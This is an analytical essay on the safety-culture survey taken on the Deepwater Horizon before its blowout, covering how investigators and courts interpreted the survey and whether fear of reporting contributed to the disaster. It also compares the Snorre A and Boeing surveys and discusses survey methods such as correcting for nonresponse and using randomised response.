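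The company's written guidance did little to fill the gaps. Some crews called the safety manual "unstructured" and "hard to navigate", and complained that it did not clearly distinguish what the company required from how to achieve it. The reviewers also found that Transocean applied its risk management policies inconsistently. These weaknesses were relevant to process safety, although much of the later attention went to the findings about fear.

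### How the reviewers reconciled fear with trust

The reviewers called the rig's culture robust and largely fair even though about half the crew reported some fear of reprisal. According to the Times, they thought the fear came from decisions made in Houston rather than decisions by the rig's own leaders. Workers trusted their supervisors but were afraid of what the company might do after an incident such as a dropped object.

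This explanation is convincing for error reports. Suppose a worker drops a wrench and tells a supervisor he has known for years. The supervisor may believe it was an honest mistake and want to protect him, but may not be able to if someone in Houston reads the report and decides to fire him. The worker can therefore say truthfully that his supervisor supports him and that he is afraid to report. The trust between them could even make concealment easier, because a sympathetic supervisor might prefer that Houston never learn of the incident, though the reviewers' published comments contain no evidence of this.

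The explanation also limits what the favourable verdict means, because the reviewers could describe the rig's culture as robust partly by treating the fear as a problem with headquarters. That distinction helps in deciding who should fix the problem. But the crew worked under managers both on the rig and at headquarters, and a rig with fair supervisors does not have a just culture if the company can overrule them.

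The evidence on hazard reports is less consistent. Almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, which fits the idea that only mistakes were dangerous to report. But if the National Commission's wording is right, 46% of the crew thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. The dropped-objects explanation does not obviously explain this. The crew may have taken "unsafe situations" to include those they had caused themselves, or most may have felt safe reporting them but known of a few colleagues who did not. Some workers may also have given more confident answers in person than on paper.

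The reviewers' praise was also conditional. They wrote that workers could approach rig management knowing they would receive full backing "if their concern is justified." This may be loose wording, and no manager can promise to act on every complaint, but a worker often cannot know whether a concern is justified until someone has stopped to check. For example, a driller who sees a strange pressure reading may have found a leak or a faulty gauge. If he expects support only when he is right, he has a reason to wait until he is sure, and by then the crew may have lost the time it needed to close the well.

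The U.S. Coast Guard found that before 20 April no crew member had called a safety time out over the rig's condition or reported unsafe conditions aboard to a government agency. This is hard to reconcile with the most favourable reading of the crew's survey answers, but it doesn't prove that they were afraid. They may not have recognised the risks, or may have thought that telling a supervisor was enough. Either way, their confidence about speaking up had largely not been tested on the kind of concern that would have stopped the drilling.

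On challenging management, the reviewers mainly found that workers felt they had little influence over the division or the company, which is different from fearing punishment for speaking up. A question about reprisal would miss this, because a worker who has given up on persuading managers in Houston can honestly answer that he is not afraid. The published findings also include little about objections to BP, such as the one Jason Anderson had made, without effect, five days before the reviewers arrived.

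## How the report was read after the blowout, 2010 to 2016

The survey could have helped prevent the blowout only if someone able to act on the results had read them in time. Lloyd's Register finished its visits on 26 March 2010, 25 days before the explosion. Many people read the findings after the disaster and disagreed about them, but it is much less clear who had read them before it.

### Who had the findings, and when

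Lloyd's Register appears to have written separate reports on the rig and on the whole North America division. The World Socialist Web Site (2010), a partisan outlet summarising the first press story, gives the rig report's length as 33 pages. The New York Times' *Oil Rig's Owner Had Safety Issue at 3 Other Wells* (2010) drew on the division-wide summary and noted that the worker surveys the newspaper had received earlier covered only the Deepwater Horizon. The summary is dated 2 July, so nobody can have read the finished version before the blowout.

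The rig report may be older than the July summary. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes passages about the Deepwater Horizon and cites them to the July summary, but the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* attributes pages in the same numbered sequence to a March 2010 survey. The pages the two cite span only 25 numbers, which would fit inside a 33-page report. Most likely, Transocean handed over both documents in one file, and the July date belongs only to the summary. But "March 2010" may be when the reviewers did the interviews, not when they finished writing.

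It is therefore unclear whether anyone on shore saw results before 20 April. The reviewers may have given the rig's managers their main impressions before leaving. The report was confidential, so BP and the Minerals Management Service, the federal regulator, would probably have seen it only if Transocean had shared it. Even an early reader might not have been alarmed, because the reviewers' overall verdict on the rig was favourable.

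### The dispute in the press, July and August 2010

*Workers on Doomed Rig Voiced Concern About Safety* (Urbina, 2010) revealed the survey to the public on 21 July, three months after the rig sank. The New York Times had obtained the survey and a 112-page equipment assessment. Some of the worst quotations were about maintenance. One worker pointed out that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock and said, "We can only work around so much."

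Other outlets repeated the criticism and often left out the praise. CBS News' *Gulf Rig Workers Had Big Safety Concerns* reported "grave concerns about safety practices and standards" and mentioned none of the favourable findings. According to *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns*, Transocean spokesman Lou Colasuonno told Reuters that presenting the survey only negatively "directly contradicts the inspectors' clearly stated findings".

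This complaint was fair about CBS but less fair about its actual target, the Times. The Times had apparently printed the reviewers' statement that almost everyone felt able to raise safety concerns, since *Fear Kills* (2010), a Government Executive column about the Times story, quotes it. The summary that Transocean gave Reuters did not refute the criticism either. It included the finding on fear, and also showed that a third of the rig's workers thought Transocean's 2007 merger with its rival GlobalSantaFe had harmed safety.

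Transocean also defended the rig's record. *Employees Have Spoken…Fear and Failed Leadership Prove Disastrous in Safety*, a blog post by the consultancy Aubrey Daniels International, quotes a spokesperson who cited seven years without a lost-time incident or a major environmental event. The consultancy asked how a company could celebrate such numbers if its staff were afraid. Serious injuries are hard to hide, so the record was probably genuine, but it did not refute the charge that workers were afraid to report mistakes that had injured nobody.

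CNN obtained the executive summary, and its story of 22 July, *Study* (Chernoff, 2010), quotes the reviewers as writing that only 46.3% of participants felt they could report "without any fear of reprisal" if their own actions had led to a potentially risky situation. The examples were forgetting to do something, damaging equipment and dropping an object. Very probably, then, the 46% published for the rig were the workers who felt safe, and the Times' 54% were everyone else, including any who were undecided. The wording also shows that the question was about reporting one's own errors, not hazards in general.

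The reviewers themselves had noticed that this figure seemed to contradict their view that the crew trusted one another. According to the Reuters story, they wrote that "a significant proportion of this is likely to be associated with dropped objects". Chernoff quotes a firmer version, in which the fear "related specifically" to reporting dropped objects. Interviews may have given the reviewers good reason to think so. But their question asked about three kinds of mistake at once, so a worker afraid to admit forgetting a step in a procedure would have given the same answer as one afraid to admit dropping a wrench.

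The second leak, in early August, made it harder to treat the problem as confined to one rig. The New York Times reported that onshore managers had imposed a stifling bureaucracy that rig workers widely resented. A worker on the Marianas said the safety manual seemed "written for the courtroom, not the oil field". A worker on the Discoverer Clear Leader complained that after an incident the company looked at the paperwork instead of how the work had been done.

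Lloyd's Register did not publicly explain at the time how it reconciled the fear with its praise. It told Energy Voice that it was cooperating with a Senate subcommittee and other inquiries, would explain the reports' content and context "in due course", and could not comment further without prejudicing the investigations. Declining to comment further was understandable for a firm that expected questions from investigators, but it left Transocean and the press to argue over a document that most readers could not see.

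### The National Commission and the Coast Guard, 2011

The National Commission gave the survey a modest role in its final report. *Changing Business as Usual*, the chapter on safety culture, says the survey "hints at the organizational roots of the problem" and quotes its favourable verdict before the weaknesses. The chapter attributes the accident to people on the rig making critical decisions separately, without appreciating how much the safety of the well depended on those decisions. The survey finding that best supports this explanation is that crews "don't always know what they don't know", which is about ignorance rather than fear.

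If the Commission took its 46% from the wording CNN quoted, it made two mistakes. It reported the share who felt safe as the share who saw fear, and it changed the subject from a worker's own mistakes to "unsafe situations". The first mistake slightly understated the fear. The second probably mattered more, because it made the finding seem more relevant to the blowout than it was. Workers who are afraid to admit their own mistakes, such as dropping a tool, might still report a leaking well.

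The Commission's lawyers used the same survey mainly as evidence about maintenance. The *Chief Counsel's Report* cites the crew's complaints that Transocean introduced new computer systems too often, before workers understood the previous ones, and gave too little support. Maintenance staff were looking forward to a 2011 dry dock visit, when they could do work that was not normally possible at sea. But the lawyers found no reason to believe that maintenance problems had contributed to the blowout, except possibly problems with the blowout preventer.

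The U.S. Coast Guard was harsher, concluding that Transocean's failure to run an effective safety management system and "instill a culture that emphasizes and ensures safety" had contributed to the disaster. It cited poorly maintained electrical equipment, gas alarms that the crew had bypassed, and a lack of training in when to shut down the engines or disconnect from the well. The six main weaknesses it listed at Transocean did not include fear of reporting.

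The Coast Guard's finding that culture contributed is also narrower than it seems, because it is mainly about why the blowout became so deadly and destroyed the rig. The Coast Guard's volume of the joint investigation begins at about 9:50 in the evening, when oil and gas reached the drill floor, and covers the explosions, fire, evacuation and sinking. A partner agency was responsible for investigating why the well had blown out.

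Lloyd's Register and the Coast Guard also disagreed about where the problem lay. Lloyd's Register had praised the rig and blamed Houston for the fear. Brian Salerno of the Coast Guard described a flawed safety culture "aboard Deepwater Horizon", according to the American Geosciences Institute's summary of his testimony. Both views could be partly right, since crew members may treat one another fairly and still switch off alarms. According to the Coast Guard, the crew silenced some gas detectors so that false alarms would not wake people. Colleagues might regard that as considerate, and a survey about trust would not reveal it.

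The Coast Guard also described how another favourable assessment went wrong. Det Norske Veritas, a certification firm, audited Transocean's safety management and endorsed the company's certificate on 21 April 2010, while the rig was burning. The firm later explained that such audits "are management system audits and not accident investigations". The Coast Guard thought the rig's many defects would together have indicated a major failure to follow the international safety code, but no single body had all the information.

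### The trial, 2013

At the trial in New Orleans, the survey became evidence against Transocean. Marine Link reports that Lloyd's Register had found "a significant level of reported mistrust between the rigs and the beach" (the offices on shore). Geoff Webster, a marine engineering expert testifying for the plaintiffs, said such mistrust could lead to disaster because crews were not reporting near misses or major hazards. He said they were afraid of being fired if they reported accidents.

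Webster's claim about major hazards goes further than the survey, which measured how many workers were afraid, not how many reports were missing. The reviewers attributed much of the fear to dropped objects and found that nearly everyone felt able to raise safety concerns. Webster was right that fear can hide near misses, and the false START cards show that the company was receiving bad information. But to support his claim, he needed an example of a major hazard that someone had noticed and kept from Houston, and the published account of his testimony doesn't contain one.

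Transocean's witnesses gave a narrower account of the accident. According to the Jackson Free Press, chief executive Steven Newman said that the company's investigation had found no "management failures" that led to the blowout. He wished the crew had done more, though he hesitated to call this blame. He also said that any worker who was worried about a job had not just the right but the obligation to stop it.

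A week later William Ambrose, who had led that investigation, explained why it had not found any. He told the court that his team had limited itself "to what happened on the rig", Bloomberg reported. It had not reviewed problems with Transocean's safety systems or earlier safety issues, which Ambrose called "a different set of issues". Newman's statement may have been accurate, but it revealed little about management, because the investigators had not examined it. They had also left out the subjects Lloyd's Register had been hired to study.

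An investigation led by engineers may naturally concentrate on equipment and events, so the narrow scope does not prove that Transocean was trying to protect its executives. BP's internal investigation was similarly limited and, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, did not analyse management and organisational factors. Still, nearly 40% of the workers surveyed thought that Transocean investigated incidents to assign blame, and an investigation that did not look beyond the rig was unlikely to change their minds.

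In September 2014 Judge Carl Barbier, who had heard the case without a jury, assigned 67% of the legal fault for the accident to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton, the cement contractor. These shares do not show whether the crew had been afraid to report problems or whether any such fear contributed to the accident.

### The Chemical Safety Board's argument, 2016

The Chemical Safety Board treated the survey as largely favourable and asked how the accident could have followed such a review. It answered by comparing what a company proclaims with what its people do.

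By that standard, the crew's praise for the THINK process was misplaced, and their good opinion of the rig's safety was based on its record of lost-time incidents. Transocean's policies for managing major hazards were stricter than the regulations required, but it did not follow them consistently. The Board concluded from the favourable findings that an assessment must examine every level of a culture, including its basic assumptions.

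As a second example, the Board cited an assessment that BP commissioned after the blowout from Kathleen Sutcliffe, an expert witness in the litigation. She concluded that the company had "succeeded in creating a well elaborated safety culture", citing its policies, its learning from incidents and its continuing efforts to improve. The Board accepted that she had found real strengths, but objected that she had not assessed whether BP followed its risk management policies at Macondo. Sutcliffe and Lloyd's Register had used different evidence, but the Board thought both had paid too little attention to what happened in practice.

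The Board wanted culture assessments to study workers' perceptions, the context of those perceptions and the organisation's underlying assumptions, and to check all of these against daily practice. An earlier review of BP's refineries, conducted after the Texas City explosion, had combined a workforce survey with interviews of corporate managers. It found that BP had emphasised personal safety over process safety and had not established a trusting and open environment. A survey can therefore contribute to critical findings when reviewers ask about process safety and include senior management.

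The Board's argument is persuasive about THINK and lost-time incidents, because the Board can compare the crew's beliefs with independent evidence. It is weaker on what Lloyd's Register missed. The reviewers had warned that crews did not know the limits of their own knowledge, which is close to identifying one of the hidden assumptions the Board was looking for. When the Board assesses the survey, it mentions that the reviewers also found inconsistent risk management and a belief among the crew that head office would not listen, but it omits their figure on fear. Some of the fault lay in how the reviewers weighed their findings, since they gave a reassuring overall verdict despite several warnings.

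An accident does not prove that a favourable assessment was wrong, because good organisations can have accidents too. The Board acknowledges this by opening its discussion with Sutcliffe's remark that a strong safety culture "cannot eliminate all accidents". Its case against Transocean therefore depends more on the evidence of neglected policies than on the blowout.

### Whether fear helped cause the blowout

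Fear of reporting could have contributed directly only if someone noticed a danger or a mistake and kept quiet, or hesitated to act, because he expected punishment. The pressure test on 20 April is the obvious place to look for such a case. The *Chief Counsel's Report* describes the crew's failure to get rid of about 1,400 pounds per square inch of pressure on the drill pipe, a sign that the cement had not sealed the well. A Transocean supervisor attributed the reading to a "bladder effect", in which heavy fluid above a rubber seal supposedly pressed on the fluid below. BP's well site leaders, Robert Kaluza and Donald Vidrine, accepted this explanation, although the supervisor had no more training in such tests than they did.

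This looks much more like a mistaken explanation than concealment, because the men knew about the pressure and discussed it. Less than a week after the blowout, Kaluza was still defending the bladder effect in an email. BP vice president Pat O'Bryan replied with several lines of question marks. Kaluza had an obvious interest in defending himself by then, but he had chosen a theory that every witness who discussed it with investigators rejected. At the trial, the drilling expert Richard Heenan said he could hardly believe the conclusion the people on the rig had reached, according to The Maritime Executive's *BP, Transocean Officials Botched Safety Tests, Witness Testifies* (2013). The Chemical Safety Board discusses fatigue, distraction and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs.

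A milder kind of fear may have discouraged the well site leaders from asking for help. The *Chief Counsel's Report* quotes Kaluza's 2009 performance review, which said he sometimes seemed to be "trying too much to impress the Houston office" by having all the answers. Vidrine's review praised him for calling shore only when he needed to. Such comments could make someone reluctant to admit confusion, even if he did not expect to be fired. O'Bryan and another BP engineer were visiting the rig during the test, but Kaluza and Vidrine did not ask them for a second opinion either.

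But Kaluza and others had called shore twice about trouble with valves in the well's steel casing, so they were evidently willing to ask for help when they knew they needed it. The Commission's lawyers mainly blamed BP for not requiring a call when a critical test gave an unexpected result. Kaluza and Vidrine also worked for BP, while the accounts of the Lloyd's Register interviews mention only Transocean workers, so the survey is not evidence that the two men were afraid, even if they were.

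There is even less evidence that fear explains the late response to the kick. The crew did not recognise the kick until gas was in the riser, so they could not have withheld a report of it before then. Once they understood the danger, at least one of them acted without waiting for approval. The U.S. Coast Guard found that the supervisor of the subsea equipment had already tried to disconnect the rig from the well by the time the captain obtained permission to do so.

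The crew's decision in those last minutes to send the flow from the well through a separator on the rig is harder to judge. The separator could not handle the pressure, and the crew could have diverted the flow over the side instead. That might have kept much of the gas away from the rig, but it would also have put oil-based mud into the sea. A crew that expected to be blamed for a spill might have avoided this, but that is speculation. Habit, haste or a failure to grasp the size of the blowout would explain the choice just as well.

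Fear could also have kept people from reporting earlier, smaller incidents to those who might have learned from them. The best documentary hint of this is an unsent draft email from David Sims, a BP manager in Houston, to John Guide, BP's manager for the well. Sims complained that a kick, a crane incident and an injury on the rig had not been reported promptly to the team on shore. The *Chief Counsel's Report* mentions the draft in a note on the two men's poor relationship. The draft does not show that anyone on the rig delayed a report out of fear. Sims was criticising Guide, and later said he had been frustrated with him.

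Transocean's staff did report what had happened in the most relevant earlier incident. In December 2009, gas entered a well in the North Sea while a Transocean crew was replacing heavy fluid with seawater, as the Deepwater Horizon's crew would do in April 2010. The North Sea crew had also relied on a barrier that had passed a pressure test. They shut the well in time, but the company lost 11.2 days and more than £5 million. Transocean investigated and wrote an advisory warning that "tested barriers can fail". It sent the advisory only to North Sea staff, on 14 April 2010, six days before the blowout. An earlier, shorter notice was available online, but nobody told the Deepwater Horizon's crew about it.

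Transocean argued that the incident involved a different kind of operation and that the advisory only restated what crews already knew. The Commission's lawyers disagreed, and found no evidence that on 20 April the crew had taken any of the five steps in the shorter notice. The reporting worked in this case, but the lesson was not distributed effectively.

Some people also objected without effect. On 17 April Guide wrote to Sims that the well site leaders were at their wits' end over last-minute changes and that "the operation is not going to succeed if we continue in this manner". Sims replied that he had to leave for dance practice and that they should talk in the afternoon, and he told Guide to stay positive until the well was finished. Sims later said he took the message as temporary frustration, and Guide's other emails that day support this. Still, Guide had clearly challenged his superior,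 and BP did not stop work to let the planning catch up. The exchange is closer to the survey's finding that workers felt they had little influence on head office than to its finding on fear.

The evidence that fear of reporting caused the misread test or the late response is therefore weak. Fear may have contributed over a longer period by reducing what Transocean learned from its mistakes, but nobody has identified a missing report that would have changed the outcome.

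The survey would also have had to lead to a very specific change to prevent the blowout. If Transocean had read the rig report in early April and promised that nobody would lose his job over a dropped object, error reporting might have improved, though probably not within three weeks. The promise would not have helped anyone interpret 1,400 pounds of pressure on a drill pipe. The warning that crews did not recognise all the hazards was more useful. Transocean could have acted on it by sending the North Sea advisory to the Gulf crews, or by requiring a call to shore after any odd result on a critical test.

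Such a call might well have been enough. Guide, Sims and two other BP engineers said they would have insisted on more testing if the well site leaders had described the bladder effect to them. The *Chief Counsel's Report* calls these statements self-serving but credible. However, the well site leaders worked for BP, so BP would have had to make the rule, whereas Transocean had commissioned the survey.

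## Whether questionnaires detect fear of reporting

The Deepwater Horizon questionnaire detected fear of reporting in about half the crew. But one rig cannot show whether questionnaires usually detect this fear, or whether poor answers tend to come before accidents. A Norwegian oil platform and the aircraft maker Boeing provide further evidence, because both had a staff survey before a serious accident. Researchers have also compared survey scores with safety records across many sites.

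### The Snorre A platform, 2003 and 2004

Snorre A, a platform off Norway owned by the oil company Statoil, is the closer parallel to Macondo. *Vulnerability and imagination in the Snorre A gas blowout and recovery* (Wackers and Coeckelbergh, 2008) describes how Statoil lost control of a well there in 2004 while preparing to reuse an old well's place on the platform for a new well. Gas boiled up through the sea. Equinor Industriminne, a website about Statoil's history, describes 35 people staying to fight the blowout after a helicopter evacuated the emergency response team at 1:25 in the morning. They regained control, but a study summarised by Sikt, a Norwegian research agency, concluded that only small margins had prevented a major accident.

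The platform's crew had taken part in a safety culture survey in 2003. Antonsen's *Assessing Safety Culture* compares the results with two investigations of the blowout to test whether such a survey can predict anything. Hindsight may have influenced the investigators, who knew about the blowout and were looking for weaknesses, but not the crew, who answered before it happened. A survey can therefore be more favourable than a later investigation even if the crew hid nothing. The platform may also have got worse in the meantime, or the questionnaire may have asked about the wrong things.

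The causes researchers have proposed for Snorre A would be hard to find by asking workers about fear. Wackers and Coeckelbergh blame a culture of optimising business performance, which had absorbed safety-critical work. The study that Sikt summarises points to Statoil's management system. A worker could honestly write that he would report any mistake he made, and still carry out a flawed plan. Wackers and Coeckelbergh also credit the crew's imagination with saving the platform, so the same people could have scored well on some parts of their culture and badly on others.

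### Boeing's 2016 survey

Boeing's November 2016 survey asked directly about fear of reporting. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. They stay on Boeing's payroll, so a manager who wants a quick approval has power over the person who is supposed to judge the design. Boeing calls the abuse of this power "undue pressure". The survey was about this problem and received 523 replies. Boeing's slides on it appear in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the record of a congressional hearing.

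| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand the process for reporting undue pressure | 97% |
| I am comfortable raising potential undue pressure with my management | 90% |
| I am confident the process will deal with the issue effectively | 82% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I am concerned about the consequences if I report it | 29% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting line | 24% |

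The 39% and 29% figures became well known. DeFazio and Larsen (2019), who chaired the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure and its aviation subcommittee, cited both in a letter to other members of Congress. In its final report on the aircraft, the committee wrote that the 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, which is somewhat stronger than the survey's wording about perceiving "potential" pressure. Boeing's definition was also broad, ranging from using pay to threaten people to not giving them enough time. Of those who had encountered such situations, 20% had done so once and 65% a few times.

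Although 90% of respondents were comfortable raising the issue with their managers, 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of respondents, or about 100 people, were both comfortable and worried. They may have trusted their own managers but worried about somebody higher up. The written comments support this explanation, since respondents said that concerns often stemmed from more senior management and that direct managers tended to understand. Lloyd's Register had explained the Deepwater Horizon crew's answers in much the same way.

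The wording of the question therefore makes a large difference to how much fear a survey shows. If Boeing had asked only whether staff were comfortable going to their managers, it would have found a problem among 10% of them. It also asked about consequences, and found a problem among nearly three times as many. When Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, testified to the committee in 2019, he stressed an even more reassuring result, that 97% understood the reporting process. That result doesn't measure fear, because employees can understand the process and still be afraid to use it.

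The FAA interviewed about 50 of these staff between August 2016 and January 2017, and undue pressure was one of the main topics. According to Boeing's slides, the FAA found no unaddressed cases. If the 50 were typical, about 15 were worried about the consequences of reporting. The interview and survey results do not strictly conflict, because the survey comments suggested that staff handled some pressure themselves without taking it further. Still, a person who fears consequences may find it easier to tick a box on a survey than to describe his manager's behaviour to an official.

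Boeing's questionnaire detected fear, but it was a poor guide to where the next accident would happen. In 2018 and 2019, two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The committee thought the 39% should have been a warning sign to Boeing and the FAA. But Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* notes that the survey covered staff working on a range of airliners. The comments raised concerns about the 787 and a services division, so a manager who followed them up would have started with the 787 rather than the 737 MAX.

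Fear does not explain everything that went wrong with MCAS either. During development, a Boeing employee who acted for the FAA asked about the software activating repeatedly. Boeing's engineers and test pilots, who could have acted on the question, discussed it and wrongly decided that repeated activation was no worse than a single activation.

Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing’s Delegated Workforce* (2022) reports that later surveys of the same group also found concern about retaliation, at 37.1% in 2019 and 24.1% in 2022. In the FAA's own 2021 survey, 35% raised conflicts of interest and a lack of independence, according to Levin's *Boeing employees’ safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA*.

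The trend is less certain than the existence of the problem. An outside firm ran the 2022 survey and developed the questions with the FAA, whereas Boeing had run the earlier ones alone, so some of the improvement may come from the change in method. Reports of the 2019 results also differ. Aviation Week gives the share who had encountered interference as 40.1%, while AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary* gives the share reporting undue pressure as 44%.

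### Whether scores go with later accidents

Research on many workplaces gives a better idea of what scores can predict, though most of it concerns personal safety. An important exception is *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014), which used a survey of staff at 63 US nuclear plant sites, 97% of the total, in the summer of 2010. It compared each site's average score with measures of how well the site ran in that year and the next.

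They also summarise meta-analyses by Clarke (2006), Christian and colleagues (2009) and Beus and colleagues (2010), each of which combines the results of earlier studies. The table gives the strength of each correlation, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in accidents that goes with variation in scores. Better scores went with fewer events, except where the correlation is close to zero.

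| Research | Evidence | Outcome | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarke, accidents before the survey | 25 studies | Involvement in accidents | 0.22 | 5% |
| Clarke, accidents after the survey | 6 studies | Involvement in accidents | 0.35 | 12% |
| Christian and colleagues | 6 studies | Accidents and injuries | 0.39 | 15% |
| Beus and colleagues | 11 studies | Injury rates | 0.24 | 6% |
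| Morrow and colleagues, same year | 63 sites, 2,876 people | Unplanned reactor shutdowns | 0.37 | 14% |
| Morrow and colleagues, next year | 63 sites, 2,876 people | Unplanned reactor shutdowns | 0.27 | 7% |
| Morrow and colleagues, same year | 63 sites, 2,876 people | Injury rate | 0.01 | 0% |
| Morrow and colleagues, next year | 63 sites, 2,876 people | Injury rate | 0.25 (not statistically significant) | 6% |

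These relationships are real but modest. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 means that a site in the worse half for survey scores has about a 62% chance of also being in the worse half for shutdowns, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. That might help a regulator decide which sites to visit first, but declaring a site safe on this basis would be reckless.

The nuclear results are encouraging for process safety. An unplanned shutdown is usually a response to unexpected or emergency conditions, so it is a better indicator of the state of a reactor's barriers than a minor injury is. Higher scores were also associated with fewer human errors in the same year, and with better control of chemical impurities in both years. The injury rate was the only one of the 11 outcomes with no significant link to the overall score in either year. But an unplanned shutdown is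 much less serious than a meltdown, and major accidents are too rare for this method to test whether surveys predict them.

The direction of causation is also unclear. The 2010 figures include months before the survey, and staff at a plant that has just had several shutdowns may think less of its management. This explains the link with the following year's shutdowns less well, though a badly run plant may stay badly run. Morrow and colleagues accept that their study cannot establish causes.

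Their survey included a six-item scale on willingness to raise concerns. One item was about not being afraid to tell a supervisor about one's own mistakes, which is almost exactly the concern the Deepwater Horizon's crew had about reporting errors. Sites with better scores on this scale had fewer unplanned shutdowns in both years (correlations of 0.29 and 0.31) and fewer human errors in the same year (0.37).

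This is the most direct evidence that answers about fear are related to process safety, but it has two weaknesses. First, willingness to raise concerns correlated closely with other parts of the survey, such as opinions of management, and it had no significant independent effect on any outcome when the researchers analyzed all nine scales together. It may therefore mainly indicate that a plant is well run in general. Second, the sites differed less on this scale than on most others. The published analysis implies that only about half the variation between site averages on this scale reflected real differences and the rest was chance, even with an average of 46 answers per site. A company comparing small teams on fear would get much noisier results.

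There is less evidence from offshore drilling and production. Morrow and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Mearns and others of 13 oil and gas installations. Installations with better scores tended to have fewer accidents, but with so few installations the results could have been due to chance.

Fear can also distort the accident figures researchers compare with the scores. If frightened workers hide their injuries, their site will have poor scores and an excellent injury record, and poor scores will seem unrelated to injuries or even linked to fewer injuries. A reactor shutdown is hard to hide, which may partly explain why the nuclear study found a clearer link with shutdowns than with injuries.

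### When frightened staff do not answer

All these results depend on who answers the survey. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff and 400 of them are afraid to report. If 40% of the frightened staff and 80% of the others respond, the company receives 160 answers from the first group and 480 from the second. Even if everyone answers honestly, only 25% of respondents (160 of 640) will say they are afraid, compared with 40% of all staff who are.

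This result would not look suspicious. The response rate is 64%, and Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor whose firm ran Boeing's 2022 survey, told Aviation Week that 30% to 40% is typical for such surveys. If a fifth of the frightened people who answer also say they are not afraid, the survey would record fear in 128 of 640 responses, or 20%, which is half the true share.

The error is easiest to calculate in odds. In the example, 400 staff are afraid and 600 are not, so the true odds of being afraid are two to three. Frightened staff are half as likely as the others to answer, so the odds among respondents are half that, or one to three, which means 25% of respondents are afraid. A company that knew both groups' response rates could reverse the calculation, but it cannot know them because it does not know which of the people who did not answer were afraid.

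The bias can also run the other way if people with grievances are more willing to answer. If the response rates in the example were swapped, so that 80% of the frightened staff and 40% of the rest answered, 57% of respondents would report fear. The true level of fear can therefore be lower than the reported one, though an employer known for punishing people has more reason to worry about silence.

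Missing answers can greatly affect the results of Boeing's later surveys. In 2022, about 71% of roughly 1,000 staff replied, and 24.1% of them were concerned about retaliation. The share among all staff was therefore between 17%, if none of the others were concerned, and 46%, if all of them were. In 2019, 60% replied and 37.1% of them were concerned, which gives a range of 22% to 62%. The extremes are implausible, but because the ranges overlap, the lower figure in 2022 does not strictly prove that fear declined. The higher response rate in 2022 is a hopeful sign, because people who expect punishment would probably not be more willing to answer.

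A company can compare the answers of people who responded at once with those of people who responded only after a reminder, on the theory that slow responders resemble people who never reply. It can also look for departments with unusually few responses. Neither check reveals what the people who didn't reply think, but a department where hardly anyone replies is worth visiting whatever the average score is.

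Surveys may also get more honest answers by asking staff whether their colleagues are afraid, rather than whether they are afraid themselves. In the nuclear survey, staff rated their personal responsibility for safety at 6.54 out of 7 on average, the highest score of the nine scales, and the answers had little relationship with how well the plants ran. Morrow and colleagues suggest that people respond more favourably about their own attitudes than about those of their colleagues or their organisation. However, fifty people could say their colleagues are afraid because of one well-known firing, so the number of yes answers would not show how many staff are afraid.

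Interviews are the usual remedy for a weak questionnaire, but they are no substitute for one when the subject is fear. On the Deepwater Horizon and at Boeing, the clearest evidence of fear came from questionnaires, while the people who talked to staff formed a more favourable view. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012), a study of Norway's rail administration, found that interviews and questionnaires gave different results, and argued that questionnaires alone were not enough. That is reasonable, since an interviewer can ask what a worker means.

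### Randomised response

Randomised response is a way of asking a sensitive question without learning any one person's answer. It works like this for the statement "I am afraid to report my mistakes":

1. Each person flips a coin where nobody else can see it.
2. Anyone who gets heads answers yes, whatever the truth.
3. Anyone who gets tails answers truthfully.

A manager who sees a yes can't tell whether it came from the coin or from fear. But the company can still estimate the total. About half the staff will say yes because of heads. The other half will say yes only if they are afraid, so the observed share of yes answers is one half plus half the true share. Rearranging this gives:

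true share = 2 × observed share − 1

If 65% of 400 people answer yes, the estimate is 2 × 0.65 − 1, or 30%.

The coin makes the estimate less precise because it adds chance variation. Suppose the true share is 30% and 400 people answer. For a direct question, the standard error (the usual margin of error divided by 1.96) is √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or 2.3 percentage points. With the coin, 65% say yes and the formula for the estimate doubles any error in that share, so the standard error is 2 × √(0.65 × 0.35/400), or 4.8 points. The usual 95% range is about 21% to 39% with the coin, compared with 26% to 34% for a direct question. The company would need more than 1,700 people to get the same precision with the coin.

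The added random error can be worth accepting if people lie when asked directly. An estimate that is off by 15 points because frightened staff deny their fear is worse than one that is usually within nine points. But the method is useless for small groups. In a team of 20, the standard error would be about 21 points, and the estimate could be negative if the coins produced few heads. A company could therefore learn that its staff are afraid to report problems, but not which manager is causing the fear.

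The protection is also incomplete. In the example, 30 of every 65 people who say yes are afraid, so a yes raises the chance that the person who gave it is afraid from 30% to 46%. Under the instructions, only people who got tails and are not afraid should say no. That makes no the safer answer, and a cautious person may give it even after getting heads. If a tenth of the people with heads do this, the observed share falls from 65% to 60% and the estimate from 30% to 20%. Some people do say no whatever the instructions, which is partly why field trials have had mixed results. Randomised response has often drawn more admissions than direct questions, but in some trials it has drawn fewer.

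Using a die instead of a coin can make answering "no" less revealing. Suppose people who roll a one must say "yes", people who roll a six must say "no", and everyone else answers truthfully. Some frightened people will say "no" because of the die, so a "no" doesn't prove that someone is unafraid. If 30% of 400 people are afraid, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, which is smaller than with the coin. But a "yes" is more revealing than with the coin, because about 68% of the people who give it are afraid. A company could change the rules, but it can't increase both precision and protection without collecting more answers.

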